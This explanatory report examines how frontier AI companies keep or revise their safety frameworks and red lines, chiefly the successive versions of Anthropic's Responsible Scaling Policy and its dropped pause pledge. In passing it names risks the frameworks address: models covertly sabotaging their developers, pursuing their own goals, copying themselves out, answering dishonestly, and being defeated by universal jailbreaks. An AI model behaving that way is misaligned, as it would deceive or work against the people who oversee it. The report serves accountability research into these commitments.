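# Whether frontier AI companies keep their published red lines and human-oversight commitments

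## What the commitments are and what counts as keeping one

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Since September 2023, a number of them have published rules for themselves. A company names abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, and states what it will do if one of its models has them. Some companies also name uses they refuse to allow, or decisions that a person must make. A red line is a stated limit of this kind on a model's capability or use. A frontier safety framework is the document in which a company explains how it tests for the most severe risks and what it does about them. Each company has its own name for this document. Anthropic calls its version the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness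 Framework.

The companies wrote these documents themselves and mostly interpret and amend them too, which makes it harder to tell whether a company kept its word.

### What a framework contains

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, divide a framework into four parts. Risk identification is the search for ways a model could cause grave harm. Risk analysis sets how much risk the company will accept and which measurements show that a model is close to that limit. Risk treatment covers safeguards such as misuse filters, monitoring, and protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Governance sets who makes decisions and who checks them. An if-then commitment links risk analysis to risk treatment by requiring safeguards to reach a stated level if a measurement of danger reaches a stated level.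 If the safeguards cannot reach that level, Stelling and colleagues think the company should commit to pausing.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes each capability threshold in words. In biology, a model reaches the lower threshold, "High", if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI runs automated tests and sets in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached the threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which decides whether the model has reached it or needs deeper study. If the model has reached it, a second report describes the safeguards and the group makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. At High, the safeguards must be in place before release. If a model reaches the upper threshold,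 "Critical", OpenAI undertakes to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, compares the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve describe protections for released models, but only nine contain capability thresholds. Nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

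### The Seoul commitments

Companies wrote most of these documents because they had promised to. On 21 May 2024, the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul, the UK government announced that it and South Korea had secured safety commitments from sixteen companies. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral AI from France, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI from China. Four more companies joined later. By METR's count, three frameworks existed by August 2024 and nine more followed.

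AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the full text, contains three commitments relevant here. Each company must set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduces it. It must explain what it will do when a model reaches a threshold, and "in the extreme" it must not develop or deploy a model whose risks it cannot bring back below the threshold. It must also publish a safety framework by the next summit, which took place in France in February 2025.

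Even the last of these commitments, to publish a safety framework by a set date, leaves room to argue about what counts as a framework. By late 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published one. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight. The difference is probably IBM and Samsung, which METR lists separately. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Mistral and Zhipu are clearer cases. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine companies by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, was still urging both to publish a framework (Zhipu under its newer name,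 Z.ai).

### Four kinds of promise

The commitments come in four kinds, and the evidence for each sits in a different place.

A capability red line, such as OpenAI's High threshold in biology, concerns what a model can do. To check whether the company kept it, an outsider needs the model's test results, its release date and some account of the safeguards in place on that date.

A use red line limits what people may do with a model, regardless of how capable the model is. For example, OpenAI prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it would not drop its objections to autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Test scores don't measure how a model is used, so judging whether a company has kept a use red line requires contracts and usage records, few of which outsiders see.

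A human-oversight promise concerns who is in charge while an AI system acts, and the evidence is mostly in the company's or the customer's own logs. A red line on use can also include such a promise. When an interviewer pressed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about his company's possible role in a deadly American strike during the campaign against Iran, he answered that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human had kept the final decision. The Future of Life Institute adds that he conceded he did not know how the military had used the system. Whether the red line held therefore depends on human oversight that Amodei could not fully describe.

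The fourth kind of commitment is a promise to publish. These promises cover the framework, the reports that accompany new models (system cards), and notices of changes to the rules. Anyone can check most of them online. Outsiders also depend on these publications to check the other commitments, so a missing system card makes those harder to verify.

### A human in the loop, a human on the loop

Two phrases recur in oversight promises, and they describe different arrangements.

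With a human in the loop, an action happens only after a person approves it. For example, a bank may hold a large transfer until the customer confirms it on her phone, and if she doesn't respond, the bank doesn't send the money.

With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal is on the loop. The learner can turn without asking permission, even when the instructor isn't watching.

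If the human isn't paying attention, the first arrangement delays the action, while the second lets it through. The second therefore works only if the watcher can intervene in time, but a company may choose it because approving every step would slow down a fast system. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes layers of protection around its models that may "alert us so we can intervene" if one fails. This describes a human on the loop and doesn't promise prior approval, but readers can confuse the two because the phrase "human oversight" covers both.

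### Why the verb matters, and the noun too

Compare three wordings from frameworks that METR collects.

Amazon writes that "we will not deploy" frontier models that exceed its risk thresholds without appropriate safeguards. If Amazon released such a model with no safeguards at all, it would violate this prohibition, whatever its intentions.

Google DeepMind writes that "we aim to share information with appropriate government authorities" about models that pose an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but only where sharing would help the development of safe AI. If the company told no government about such a model, it could still say that it had aimed to share the information, or that sharing it would not have helped.

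Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, has set a threshold that triggers safety work, but says "we may update this threshold upward over time". Magic cannot break that statement, because it only grants a permission. However, it weakens the accompanying promise to do the safety work, since Magic can postpone the work by raising the threshold.

The firmness of a commitment depends on more than its verb. Amazon's "will not" is firm, but "appropriate safeguards" is soft, so if Amazon released a model with weak safeguards, people could disagree about whether it had broken its commitment, and the wording would not be precise enough to resolve the dispute. OpenAI writes that it "could adjust" its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. This is a competitor clause, which lets a company relax a requirement because of what other developers do.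 OpenAI attaches conditions to the clause, even though its wording sounds the loosest of all. The company must rigorously confirm what the rival did, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and stay more protective than the rival. An outsider could catch OpenAI breaking at least one of these conditions, the public acknowledgement, if the change itself came to light.

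A precise commitment can still be lenient. In the version METR quotes, xAI's conditions for releasing a model include a dishonesty rate below 50% on a test called MASK. Anyone with the result can check whether a model meets that condition, but a model that is dishonest in 49% of the test's cases would meet it.

The Seoul signatories agreed that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", according to the text in AGORA. Current practice falls short of this standard. OpenAI bases its decision on test scores but also on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which outsiders cannot reproduce. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and found commitments so vague that readers often cannot determine whether a company has kept them.

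Researchers can supply the missing precision themselves. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) turns promises that companies made to the US government into a scoring sheet. Where the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", the researchers score whether a company empowers an explicitly mentioned team of that kind. But this test is partly the researchers' own interpretation, so a company that fails it can object that it never agreed to that reading.

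### Five verdicts

Suppose a company pledges, "We will not release any model that scores above 50% on the Harbour test," a test invented for this example. This is about as clear as such pledges get, but it can still have five different outcomes.

| Verdict | What happens to the pledge |
|---|---|
| Kept | A new model scores 58%. The company holds it back and leaves the pledge as it was. |
| Broken | A new model scores 58%. The company releases it while the pledge is in force. |
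| Revised before it applied | The company's best model scores 44%. The company raises the limit to 70% and, some months later, releases a model that scores 58%. |
| Reinterpreted | A new model scores 58%. The company releases it and explains that the limit refers to scores without web search, where the model gets 46%. The text of the pledge does not change. |
| Cannot be judged from public records | The company releases a new model, announces that it respects the limit, and publishes no score. |

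One borderline case is a company whose models all score below 50%. It has kept the pledge, but it never had to hold back, so its record is weak evidence of what it would do if a model scored 58%. The evidence is strongest when the condition was met and the company gave up a lot by holding back.

Whether a company broke a commitment or revised it depends on the order of events. Say the model scores 58% in March, the company raises the limit in April, and the release follows in May. The company complies with its text on the day of release, but the pledge already covered that model in March, so the fair verdict is that the company broke it and then changed the wording. Outsiders can reach this verdict only if they know when the test took place. Companies routinely publish release dates, but they don't routinely publish the date of the first worrying score. Without that date, the case belongs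 in the last row.

Reinterpreting a pledge isn't necessarily dishonest. The pledge did not mention web search, perhaps because its writers never considered it. But a reading deserves much less trust if the company first stated it after seeing the score it excuses.

The last verdict neither clears a company nor accuses it of breaking a commitment. Outsiders often can't avoid this verdict by running the test on the released model. OpenAI, for example, aims to run its dangerous-capability tests on a version that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds. The public version does refuse, so an outsider's score may be lower because of refusals rather than because the model is less capable.

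### The right to rewrite

Magic pledged that once a model passed 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public test of programming skill, the company would build a full system of dangerous-capability tests and planned protections before substantial further development or public release. It also reserved the right, with its board's approval, to raise the threshold or switch to a different test.

Magic's framework provides for its own revision, as do all twelve frameworks in METR's comparison. Only eight of the twelve contain conditions for halting development. Under the Seoul text, too, the signatories' approaches "may evolve", and the companies must then give the public an update with their reasons.

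There is a good case for letting companies revise their commitments. The science of testing models is young, and a threshold that looked alarming in 2024 may turn out to be harmless or to measure the wrong thing. A company shouldn't have to hold back a safe model forever because of a bad test it chose years earlier. Revision can also make a rule stricter.

But an if-then commitment is valuable because the company makes it early, before it has a finished model and pressure from a close rival. Others then act on it. Stelling and colleagues list regulators, investors and firms that build products on the models among those with a use for the frameworks, and an employee may take a job partly because of one. If the company may change its promised response as the triggering condition approaches, these people relied on a weaker commitment than they thought, even if the company followed its amendment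 procedure. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause raises this problem. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and justify material changes to their frameworks, but it doesn't forbid such changes.

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI undertook to halt development at the Critical threshold, but it also wrote that "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level". Anyone counting on the halt therefore had fair warning that the commitment might change first. In August 2026, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said that it was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it. A verdict of "revised before it applied" addresses only whether OpenAI was entitled to change the framework, not whether the new version protects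 people as well as the old one did.

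## How outsiders detect a moved threshold

Whether a company kept a commitment depends on the wording in force at the time, and companies change their wording often. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Anyone can find most of the changes by comparing the old and new texts, but a moved threshold is harder to detect when the text stays the same.

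### Comparing two versions

An outsider first needs the old and new versions of the policy. Anthropic (2026) lists its past versions on its policy page, so finding them takes a few minutes. If a company overwrites the old file, the outsider needs a copy that somebody saved beforehand.

Next, the reader matches each clause in the old text to its counterpart in the new one by content, because headings can change between versions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) has a table of thresholds with a row headed "High-stakes sabotage opportunities". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has nearly the same row under the heading "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". Someone who searched the newer document for the old heading would find nothing and might report that Anthropic had deleted the threshold.

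The opposite mistake is to find a familiar requirement and assume it still binds the company. When Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026, it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that some of these recommendations were unilateral commitments in the old policy.

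After lining up the clauses, the reader sorts the changes into five categories: the trigger (the ability that sets off the promise), the test (how the company finds out whether a model has that ability), the required response, the scope (which models, attackers or uses the rule covers) and the exceptions. Anthropic's October 2024 revision (version 2.0) changed all five, according to the changelog reprinted in Anthropic's later versions. In the table, AI Safety Level (ASL) is Anthropic's term for its graded sets of safeguards, with ASL-3 stricter than ASL-2.

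| What changed | Example from version 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Anthropic added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development. |
| Test | Anthropic replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from the threshold. |
| Required response | If a model could replicate and adapt on its own, Anthropic would now test it further and prepare stronger safeguards faster. Before, stricter safeguards followed automatically. |
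| Scope | ASL-2 security no longer had to stop distillation attacks, in which an attacker trains a copy on the model's answers. |
| Exceptions | For internal use and trusted users, ASL-3 now required access controls and monitoring instead of the intensive attack testing that public systems must pass. |

Outsiders can judge whether an edit loosened or tightened a threshold by applying the old and new wordings to hypothetical models. If the edit is only a clarification, both wordings give the same answer in every case that the old one clearly decided. If a model would meet the old threshold but not the new one, the edit loosened the rule for that model, whatever the company calls it. The same edit can tighten the rule for a different model.

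Finally, the reader can compare the date of each version with the dates of tests and releases. An edit made a week before a launch needs a better explanation than one made a year before any model comes near the threshold, which looks like maintenance. Outsiders may get no warning of either edit, because Anthropic commits only to publishing a new version on or before the day it takes effect.

### What the tools catch and miss

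A company's own changelog is the quickest place to look, and sometimes the only source. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed there that it had finished a round of tests three days late, which no outsider could have known. (It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six.)

But companies write their own changelogs and have an interest in how the changes look. For version 2.1, of March 2025, the web page lists new thresholds and a new commitment to reconsider the thresholds whenever safeguards go up a level. The longer changelog inside the policy, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) reprints, adds that the company had dropped an older commitment "to define ASL-N+1 evaluations by the time we develop ASL-N models". This meant writing the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models that needed the current one. Anthropic said it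 dropped the commitment because dangerous abilities don't arrive in tidy levels. Someone who read only the web page would have thought that version 2.1 added a commitment and removed none. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a news article from May 2025, drew attention to the omission.

Something similar happened with version 3.1, of April 2026. On its web page Anthropic describes two minor updates, "neither of which significantly change the substance of the policy". In the document's changelog it lists three, and acknowledges that one "involves some substantive changes". The update missing from the web page concerned internal feedback on Risk Reports, the accounts of its models' dangers that Anthropic now publishes every three to six months. Anthropic promised comments from "separate internal reviewers" in version 3.0, but in version 3.4 it promises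 to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback". This small edit removes "separate", the only word that committed Anthropic to some independence in the review.

A marked-up comparison, which companies call a redline, avoids this problem because software produces it and leaves nothing out. But it gives a corrected comma the same prominence as a narrowed footnote, so someone still has to read it with the five heads in mind. Anthropic's page lists redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but none for the rewrites, 2.0 and 3.0. A redline of a rewrite would mark nearly everything as changed, so people have to compare those texts by hand. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* did this for version 2.0 and found that the old policy had aimed at "containment", meaning protection against both theft and a model copying itself out, while the new one covered only theft. The changelog for version 2.0 does not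 mention the difference. The comparison adds that containment had hardly mattered at ASL-3, so the practical loss at that level was small.

Web archives help when the original version of a policy is no longer online. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine stores dated copies of public pages. These copies are good evidence if a company replaces a file without notice, because the company doesn't control them. However, they only show that a change happened between two dates. If the archive holds copies from 3 March and 20 March, an edit between them could have come before or after a launch on 10 March. The archive may also have stored a policy page without the PDF it links to.

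Open Terms Archive, a public project that began by tracking terms of service and privacy policies, checks more often. Contributors choose a document, and the project's software downloads it at regular intervals and records each change with its date. This works best for a document that stays at one address. Anthropic issues each version of its policy as a separate PDF, so a tracker pointed at the old PDF would never record a change. The tracker would need to be pointed at the page that lists the versions. The archive also has no record of a company's safety framework unless a contributor has chosen it.

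People can notice things that this software can't. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, runs a dashboard called Watchtower, which tracks changes to companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes how the group works. For example, when Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model, the group asked whether Google had published new risk tests. A spokesperson answered that the tests of an earlier model still applied, which comparing documents would not have revealed. But Watchtower depends on what its staff notice and how they read the rules. The group also has a position, with Gallagher arguing that companies should not write the standards by which others judge them. Watchtower's entries are therefore best treated as leads to check against the original documents.

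### Four ways a threshold moves

A village with a speed limit of 50 km/h could let some drivers go faster past its school in four ways, only the first of which changes the number on the sign. The council could raise the limit to 70. It could install a camera that measures average speed over two kilometres, so that a short burst past the school no longer counts. It could exempt delivery vans. Or the police could announce that the limit was only ever meant for school hours.

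Companies move the thresholds in their safety frameworks in four ways: they change the text, change the test, narrow the scope, or reinterpret text they leave unchanged. Comparing versions of a framework reliably reveals changes to the text. It reveals a narrower scope only if the company wrote the change down, often in a footnote or a definition. A changed test usually appears in a system card, if it appears anywhere.

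A changed interpretation tends to surface only when someone challenges a release. After someone challenged the release of OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI called its own framework's wording ambiguous. The categories can also overlap, because a company can narrow a rule's scope by reinterpreting it. By Gallagher's account, xAI released a coding model that exceeded the company's limit on dishonest answers and explained that the limit did not apply because the model was meant for coding.

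### May 2025: which insiders count

The ASL-3 security standard is supposed to stop most attackers from stealing a model's weights. The main text of versions 2.1 and 2.2 lists the same attackers that the standard must cover, including "internal employees", but the versions differ in a footnote to those two words.

In version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to mitigate "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force from 14 May 2025, covers "basic insider risk" and excludes "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". Either sophistication or state compromise is now enough to exclude an insider, whereas version 2.1 required both high sophistication and state compromise.

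"Sophisticated" also has an unusual definition here, based on access and not skill. It covers any insider who has standing access to "systems that process model weights" or can request it for a limited time. A brilliant hacker in the sales department who can't get such access is a basic insider. Anthropic does not say in the footnote how many employees can request access or which systems count, so an outsider can't tell how much of the staff the exclusion covers.

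Both versions excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, including those that use compromised insiders, so the edit mainly added an exclusion for employees with access who steal for themselves, a criminal gang or a rival company.

Anthropic called this a minor revision and gave its reasons in the changelog. The biological danger behind ASL-3 comes from many people using an unguarded model, and they are more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats all of the model's safeguards) than through theft. Few employees could steal a model, so they barely change the risk. ASL-3 security is also meant to address the danger from models that automate AI research, but that danger generally doesn't depend on theft.

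This edit loosened the standard by narrowing its scope. A security team with no defence against a dishonest engineer who had access would have failed under the old wording but could pass under the new one. The reasons may justify the looser rule, but they don't cover the case of a single thief who posts the weights online. That would give many people an unguarded model, which is the danger Anthropic describes.

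Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 eight days after the edit, which raises an obvious suspicion that it could not have met the old wording in time. Anthropic explained the edit in terms of threats and did not say whether it could have met the old wording, so the suspicion remains unproven. Judged on the dates alone, the commitment was "revised before it applied". The verdict would be harsher if Anthropic's tests had already shown before 14 May that the model needed ASL-3.

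### April 2026: what counts as twice as fast

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which a model crosses if it "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic must then get an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers the model, and must delay further development in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its rivals.

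Five weeks later, in version 3.1, Anthropic replaced this with two alternative triggers. The first is that its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration". For this, Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research is substantially responsible, so that the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration".

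Anthropic said it changed the wording because readers had found the old version unclear. Some might have taken it to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is much easier than doubling progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and better algorithms triple what each unit of it achieves, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two normal years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a year at double speed needs a gain of 81. If AI tools make researchers twice as productive, and they deliver two years of algorithmic improvement in one, algorithms contribute a factor of 9. If computing power still only triples, the total gain is 3 × 9 = 27, far short of 81.

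The edit clarifies this point without changing it, since the old text referred to progress and Anthropic confirmed that meaning. The other edits change the rule itself. The first trigger is new and makes the rule stricter, because a company whose models could replace its whole research staff would now cross the threshold even if nobody had measured any acceleration. The rule is also slightly looser in one respect, because the acceleration must now be linked to automated research.

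The old baseline was the pace of progress from 2018 to 2024, which outsiders could at least estimate from public records. The new baseline is the pace progress would have had without AI help, which nobody can observe. The threshold is now easier to cross if progress would have slowed without that help, and harder if it would have sped up. In both cases, outsiders will find it more difficult to challenge Anthropic's answer on whether the threshold has been crossed.

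Anthropic changed the definition again in July, in version 3.4. Progress must now be double both the rate expected without AI help and the fastest sustained rate Anthropic saw before AI contributed much. The trend must also be one that "seems likely to lead" to further acceleration, where previously "could" was enough. If progress without AI would have fallen to half its earlier best, and AI tools brought it back up to that best, progress would be double the rate expected without AI. That would meet the numerical condition in version 3.1 but not the one in version 3.4.

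Anthropic defends this result by arguing that the threshold is meant to catch runaway self-improvement, and that if AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, the trend may simply continue. That aim is sensible, but the July edit loosens the second trigger. The threshold has had three definitions in under five months, and the company admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### May 2026: from helping experts to replacing them

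Version 3.3 revised the higher of Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers novel weapons. In version 3.1, that threshold was AI that could "significantly help threat actors", such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", make and use weapons with the potential for extreme damage. The new threshold is AI that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits such projects. The new wording is quoted from version 3.4, whose changelog records no further change to this threshold.

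| Element | Old wording | New wording | Effect on the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's contribution | Significant help | Replaces one of a few hundred world-leading specialists | Harder to reach |
| Extent of the work | Making or obtaining a weapon and using it | The whole path from designing a novel weapon to using it | Harder to reach |
| Damage | "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19" | "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19" | Easier to reach |
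| The team | Moderately resourced, with experts (as an example) | Millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes (as an example) | Unclear |
| Point of comparison | None | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Easier to reach |

The last row fixes the point of comparison. Otherwise, a company could measure each new model against the tools already available, find only a small improvement every time, and never reach the threshold.

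Anthropic said that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern". *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in the third-party document tracker ConductAtlas, records that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 presented the change as a clarification. ConductAtlas gives the entry only medium confidence. If the entry is accurate, Anthropic's description of the change is hard to reconcile with the old and new texts.

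The edit loosened the threshold for some models and tightened it for others. If a year counts as significant help, the old wording covered a model that saves an expert team a year of work on a weapon far worse than COVID-19 but can't replace the experts. The new wording doesn't cover that model, but it newly covers one that could replace a missing specialist only for a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19.

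The looser threshold is more definite than "significantly help", which could mean many things. People can at least argue from evidence about whether a well-funded team still needs to recruit a specialist. But the loosening probably matters more than the added clarity, because models are likely to become useful to experts well before they can replace them.

### A test that moved while the text stood still

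Anthropic's policy until February 2026 defined a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would reach once it could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. If a model reached it, Anthropic had to apply ASL-3 security and write an "affirmative case", a document that identifies the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels.

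The policy offered a simple way to rule the threshold out. If a model could not complete a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours, it could not replace a researcher. Once a model could do such tasks, Anthropic had to test for the threshold itself, but the policy set no passing score for that test. The company had to argue that the model fell short or else "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

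On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that it had determined Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. It also wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". When it launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised not to rely on such assessments alone, but also to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. These reports assess the danger that a model might covertly work against its developer. Anthropic published the public version of the Opus 4.6 report on the day of the announcement, so it kept the promise for the first model covered.

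The definition of the threshold had not changed, but the evidence used to place a model below it had. Another laboratory could try to reproduce a model's failures on a list of tasks, but not a judgement about whether the model could replace a junior researcher. The policy would also have treated the threshold as crossed once Anthropic could not rule it out, and Anthropic's wording leaves open how much difficulty in ruling it out counts as being unable to do so.

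In Anthropic's favour, the practical difference was modest, because ASL-3 security was already in place and a sabotage risk report covers much of what an affirmative case would. The company also disclosed its doubts when it could have kept them to itself. But it produced the report under a separate promise, so the policy's requirement to show that the risks were at acceptable levels did not formally apply. Outsiders cannot judge from the announcement whether Opus 4.6 was really below the threshold.

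Two weeks later Anthropic published version 3.0, and its table of thresholds has no row for replacing an entry-level researcher.

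## Anthropic's pause commitment across policy versions

From September 2023 to February 2026, Anthropic told the public that it would stop building more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. It removed this pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. People disagree about whether removing it broke a promise, and the answer depends on how firm the pledge was and what people did because of it.

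### The pledge in three wordings

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic wrote that "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of its next models if its ability to train larger and more capable models outpaced its ability to follow its own safety procedures. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reprints this sentence as quoted to a critic by Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic employee, who pointed out that it was in big bold type on the second page.

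Anthropic allowed itself a narrow exception under which it might loosen its own restrictions. GovAI quotes it as covering an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent.

In its October 2024 announcement of version 2.0, reprinted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Anthropic said it was maintaining its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". This implies a commitment to pause, though it doesn't use the word, because Anthropic would have to stop training if it lacked those safeguards. In the May 2025 summary of version 2.2, Anthropic still called the whole policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" that could cause a catastrophe, unless its measures kept the risks acceptable.

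By 2024 the exception had become broader. According to GovAI, a footnote in version 2.0 let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation. An ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards was now enough to trigger the exception, which in 2023 had required something close to a malicious actor.

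In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic set out the measures it believes would keep the risks low if every developer adopted them, but wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also stopped describing the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

### What version 3.0 put in its place

Under the earlier versions, Anthropic had to pause if it couldn't provide the safeguards that a threshold required. Version 3.0 instead pairs each threshold with Anthropic's own plan and a recommendation for the whole industry.

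| Threshold in version 3.0 | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helping expert-backed teams make novel weapons of these kinds | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on the worst threats | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security against theft by states |
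| Sabotage by AI systems that have wide access and that people rely on heavily | Describe the systems' abilities, behaviour and monitoring in Risk Reports | Make a strong argument that the systems won't carry out such sabotage |
| Automating or dramatically speeding up research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, and test models' behaviour | Make a strong argument that neither a leading state nor the developer's own staff could use the model to cause a catastrophe |

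For automated research, the recommended controls on staff apply even to the chief executive. Anthropic's own plan for this area consists of projects and reports, and the company says it cannot unilaterally guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

GovAI lists security at Level 4 on a scale by the research organisation RAND among the recommendations that used to be Anthropic's own obligations. This level, which the old policy called the ASL-4 security standard, would protect a model's weights against theft by states. Anthropic had never clearly defined its ASL-4 standards, so the promise it gave up had only partly specified when it would stop.

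The ASL-3 protections stayed in force. These include classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests and answers), access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the filters, rewards for people who report ways around the filters, and security controls. Anthropic may change the details, but it firmly promises "equally or more robust measures over time", regardless of what its rivals do. However, GovAI notes that Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy without explanation.

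Two new kinds of document are meant to replace the pressure that the pledge provided. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, safeguards, policy and alignment (making models behave as intended). Anthropic grades its own progress in public, but the goals are "not hard commitments". The company says it will try to avoid weakening a goal merely because it can't reach it. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had reached two goals: launching its ambitious security research projects, and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data-retention policies could improve its safeguards. Launching a project is much easier than achieving its aims, and Anthropic then replaced the launch goal with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

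Anthropic's Risk Reports cover all its public models and any internal models it believes pose significant additional risks. In each report, Anthropic must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the dangers. If it finds that AI like its own poses a high risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly because rivals pose the same risk, it must compare its safeguards with theirs. It must also describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Much of this resembles the 2024 competitor clause, but the duties in that clause applied only if Anthropic departed from a stricter rule.

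GovAI considers the reports a real gain, because no other frontier company gives a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed. But Anthropic could report an unacceptably high risk and release the model anyway. GovAI doubts that such a report would cause as much alarm as a broken pause pledge would have.

### When Anthropic would still delay

In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations:

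- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has a "highly capable" model, or will have one imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic will then delay as needed until it can strongly argue that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The obligation ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **All the relevant rivals are careful.** There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic will then delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their overall level of protection, as far as it can judge.

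The appendix also covers the case where a rival adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

"Highly capable" here means meeting the threshold for automating or dramatically accelerating AI research, which Anthropic has redefined twice since February. If a model helped experts build a novel biological weapon but fell short of this threshold, neither promise of delay would apply, and Anthropic would be committed only to the protections in its own plan.

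Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all about to finish highly capable models. One rival can show that it has contained the risks, and the other can't. Anthropic doesn't have to delay, because it isn't clearly ahead and not all of its competitors are careful. This case is plausible, since several companies are competing and they differ in how careful they are.

Anthropic would also be free to proceed if it didn't know what its rivals had. Both promises require clear or strong evidence about other companies, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether they apply. A lack of adequate safeguards was a reason to stop under the old pledge, but under the new one Anthropic can carry on if it lacks evidence about competitors. GovAI says the baseline has changed from strict safeguards that Anthropic could lower if others didn't follow to weaker ones that it raises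 if others do.

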